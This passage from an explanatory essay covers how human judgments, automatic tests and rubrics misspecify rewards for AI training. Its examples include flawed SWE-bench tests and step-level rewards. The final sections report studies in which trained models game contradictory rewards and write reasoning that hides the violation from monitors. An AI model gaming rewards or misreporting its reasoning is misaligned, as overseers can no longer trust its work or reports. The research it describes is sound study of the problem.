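| 40 customers who can't reach the porch | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3.6 |

The porch wins 60% of comparisons. A learner that treats the verdicts as coming from one slightly unreliable customer will score the porch above the hall, although the hall has the higher average value. If the customers had split evenly, the learner would have inferred that everyone was indifferent, even if every customer had a strong preference.

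Pooled verdicts may not form a ranking. Suppose three raters rank a hall, a porch and a neighbour's flat. From best to worst, the first ranks them hall, porch, flat; the second porch, flat, hall; and the third flat, hall, porch. Two of the three prefer the hall to the porch, two prefer the porch to the flat, and two prefer the flat to the hall. No scores can represent these majority preferences, because each option would need a higher score than the next in a cycle.

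Recording who gave each verdict lets the learner fit a separate preference for each customer. The developer still has to decide how to weigh one customer against another, because comparisons leave the zero and unit of each customer's scores arbitrary.

### Means mistaken for ends

Raters also judge an outcome by what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. An AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

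Their main example shows how much damage this can do. It has three states, which we can illustrate with a courier:

- At the depot, each minute is worth 0 and has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing an order.
- At the customer's door, each minute of ringing the bell is worth −1 because of the noise. After a minute, the courier can hand over the parcel or keep ringing.
- Handing over the parcel takes a minute and is worth 20. The courier then returns to the depot.

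A courier who delivers promptly earns 19 in an average round of 102 minutes, or about 0.19 per minute. Ringing forever earns −1 per minute, the worst possible result. If the customer likes hearing the bell because it means a parcel has arrived, a learned reward might give the bell 1 point instead of −1. Delivering promptly would then earn about 0.21 per minute, while ringing forever would earn 1. Even a reward of just over 0.2 for the bell would make the courier ring forever.

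Raters' choices can produce such a reward. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a rater judges a fragment of a run by its rewards plus the value she expects after its last state. The standard learning method assumes that she counts only the rewards in the fragment. If the raters compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns each state's future value, plus a constant, as its reward. Ringing the bell then scores 18.6 points more than waiting at the depot, almost as much as the 19.8 for handing over a parcel.

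The shaping method described earlier avoids this by rewarding *changes* in future value. The courier would gain 18.6 points on reaching the door and nothing more for continuing to ring, whereas the learned reward gives it the full 18.6 points every minute.

Longer fragments give a mixture of reward and future value. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture leads to endless ringing if deliveries are valuable enough and orders rare enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. Comparing complete runs would avoid the problem, because no future value remains at the end of a run, but complete runs take longer to judge and don't show which step deserves credit.

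### Tests that draw the lines in the wrong places

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic tests, and a deterministic test gives the same result each time. But automatic tests can reject good work or accept bad work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the code before the fix. Its solution has to pass hidden tests, some that check the fix and others that check that existing features still work.

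OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, or 27.6% of the set. OpenAI chose the problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation and rejected many working solutions.
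- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails. In a second problem, the tests check all three faults that the original fix dealt with, but the description covers only one.

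Because OpenAI picked hard problems, 59.4% can't be used to estimate the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. But it found about 82 flawed problems, so at least about 16% of all 500 are flawed.

Tests can also accept solutions that people would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) finds that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied agents from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after criticism, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on their abilities.

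OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, finds 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

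Some broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

If a program has to pass every test, adding tests can fix only one of these errors. A new test can reject programs that used to pass, but a good program that already failed will still fail unless someone removes or loosens a test. A finite set of tests also can't distinguish a correct program from one that stores the expected answers and is wrong on every other input.

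A pass can also have more than one explanation. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. The pass didn't show whether the model had worked out the solution or remembered it.

### Judging the steps

Developers can also show the evaluator more of the run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, with a *process reward*, which adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain if a reliable verifier exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give more detailed guidance but are harder to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if they are badly designed.

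*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how often a single score for the whole response gives individual steps the wrong reward. In responses with the right final answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong but received the same reward as the correct steps. In responses with the wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct but received the same penalty as the mistakes. On six reasoning benchmarks, scoring each step against a rubric outperformed the other reinforcement learning methods tested.

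Suppose a student makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out. Someone who sees only the final answer has to give this solution the same score as a correct one, just as the customer had to score two identical photographs equally. Someone who also sees the steps can score the two solutions differently. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) targets this kind of solution by using a model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem.

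In medicine, an answer may be right even though the evidence doesn't support the reasoning behind it. *FaithMed* (2026) has a model judge each step by the criteria relevant at that point, then compares the step with others taken in a similar situation with similar evidence. A search for more evidence can then receive credit for being better than the alternatives, even if the final answer is wrong.

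Choosing how to combine the two kinds of reward also means choosing between preferences. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions from long documents. Its rubric counts how many of the relevant names and things from the correct chain of reasoning appear in the response. Rewarding this in every response would encourage a model to list whatever the documents mention, so only responses with a correct answer can earn the extra reward. As a result, two responses with wrong answers receive the same reward, even if one reasons better than the other.

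*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) does nearly the opposite. A response earns the full reward if its final answer and intermediate results are all correct, even if it took an unexpected route, so unusual methods that succeed are not penalized. The grader considers the quality of the process only when some of these results are wrong. *LongTraceRL* instead guards against rewarding a display of effort without success.

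Seeing the steps makes the observation map more detailed and lets the evaluator rank histories as well as end results. But the written steps are only part of what happened, and a model may reach its answer in a way they don't reveal.

### Rubrics as a vocabulary

A rubric names features for the grader to check, so it also covers answers that nobody has seen yet. Ten yes-or-no criteria can sort answers into up to 1,024 kinds.

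A grader loses much of this expressive power if it reports only a total. Ten equally weighted pass/fail criteria give only 11 possible totals, and 252 different kinds of answer share a total of five. Unequal weights can separate more kinds, but they still can't express every ranking.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "makes a factual claim" and "cites a source". The developer wants a source when there is a factual claim and no source when there isn't one:

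| Factual claim? | Source? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

The first two rows always have the same total score as the last two, so no weights work, just as no Markov reward can express "take different routes". The developer can fix this by adding a criterion for the combination, such as "cites a source exactly when one is needed", but must first notice that the combination matters.

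The grader also has to apply the criteria as the developer intended. If a rubric includes "the patient was not harmed" but the grader is given only the discharge record, it has to guess whether the patient was harmed, and its verdicts still depend only on that record.

### When words and rewards conflict

Instructions and critiques can express preferences that judgments of outcomes can't. A customer who sees only photographs can't reward a courier for keeping the vase whole, but she can write "please don't break the vase". A critique such as "good, but ring the bell next time" identifies what to change and why, which a low score does not. A language model can apply such a sentence to new cases because pretraining has given it concepts that usually match the speaker's.

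Words don't necessarily determine what a system learns if the rewards favour something else. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on tasks in which the reward contradicted the intent. They trained a second copy of each model on the same requests with a reward that matched the intent. The table shows how often each version produced the unwanted behaviour after training:

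| Intent | What the contradictory reward favoured | Matching reward | Contradictory reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a stated word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two equally popular answers equally | Preferring the answer from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes all ten tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

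Averaged over all models and tasks, the unwanted behaviour occurred 87% of the time with the contradictory reward and 5% with the matching one. The word limit was clear and easy to express, so a limited vocabulary can't explain the failure. The rewards contradicted the instruction, and the models followed the rewards. In their written reasoning, the models mostly kept discussing how to stay within the limit, even when their answers were up to three times too long, so a grader who read the reasoning could easily have missed the change.

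When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the requests, the models exceeded it 89% of the time on average, compared with 100% when the requests included it. The whole difference came from one model, which fell from 100% to 66%. The instruction may have helped that model learn to violate it by stating the number on which the reward depended.

These rewards were designed to contradict the intent in every training example. Developers' rewards more often agree with their instructions in most cases and depart from them in a few, and the experiment doesn't measure how models behave under such rewards.

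The same study also shows how a pretrained model can turn a limited set of scores into a general rule. Yan and Hewitt collected answers from different stages of training, chose the five requests whose rewards varied most, and had another language model write eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased the reward of an untrained copy when added to the request.

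In the first task, answers "exceeding the 1,351-word limit" received high rewards. A learner that could only tell whether two answers were the same could never have found this rule, because it couldn't represent length.

According to one description of the programming task, the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. The actual reward also required a solution to *pass* at least one. The description fitted most of what the model had seen, but a program that failed every test would have matched the description and received no reward. Some of the trained models' programs did fail every test.
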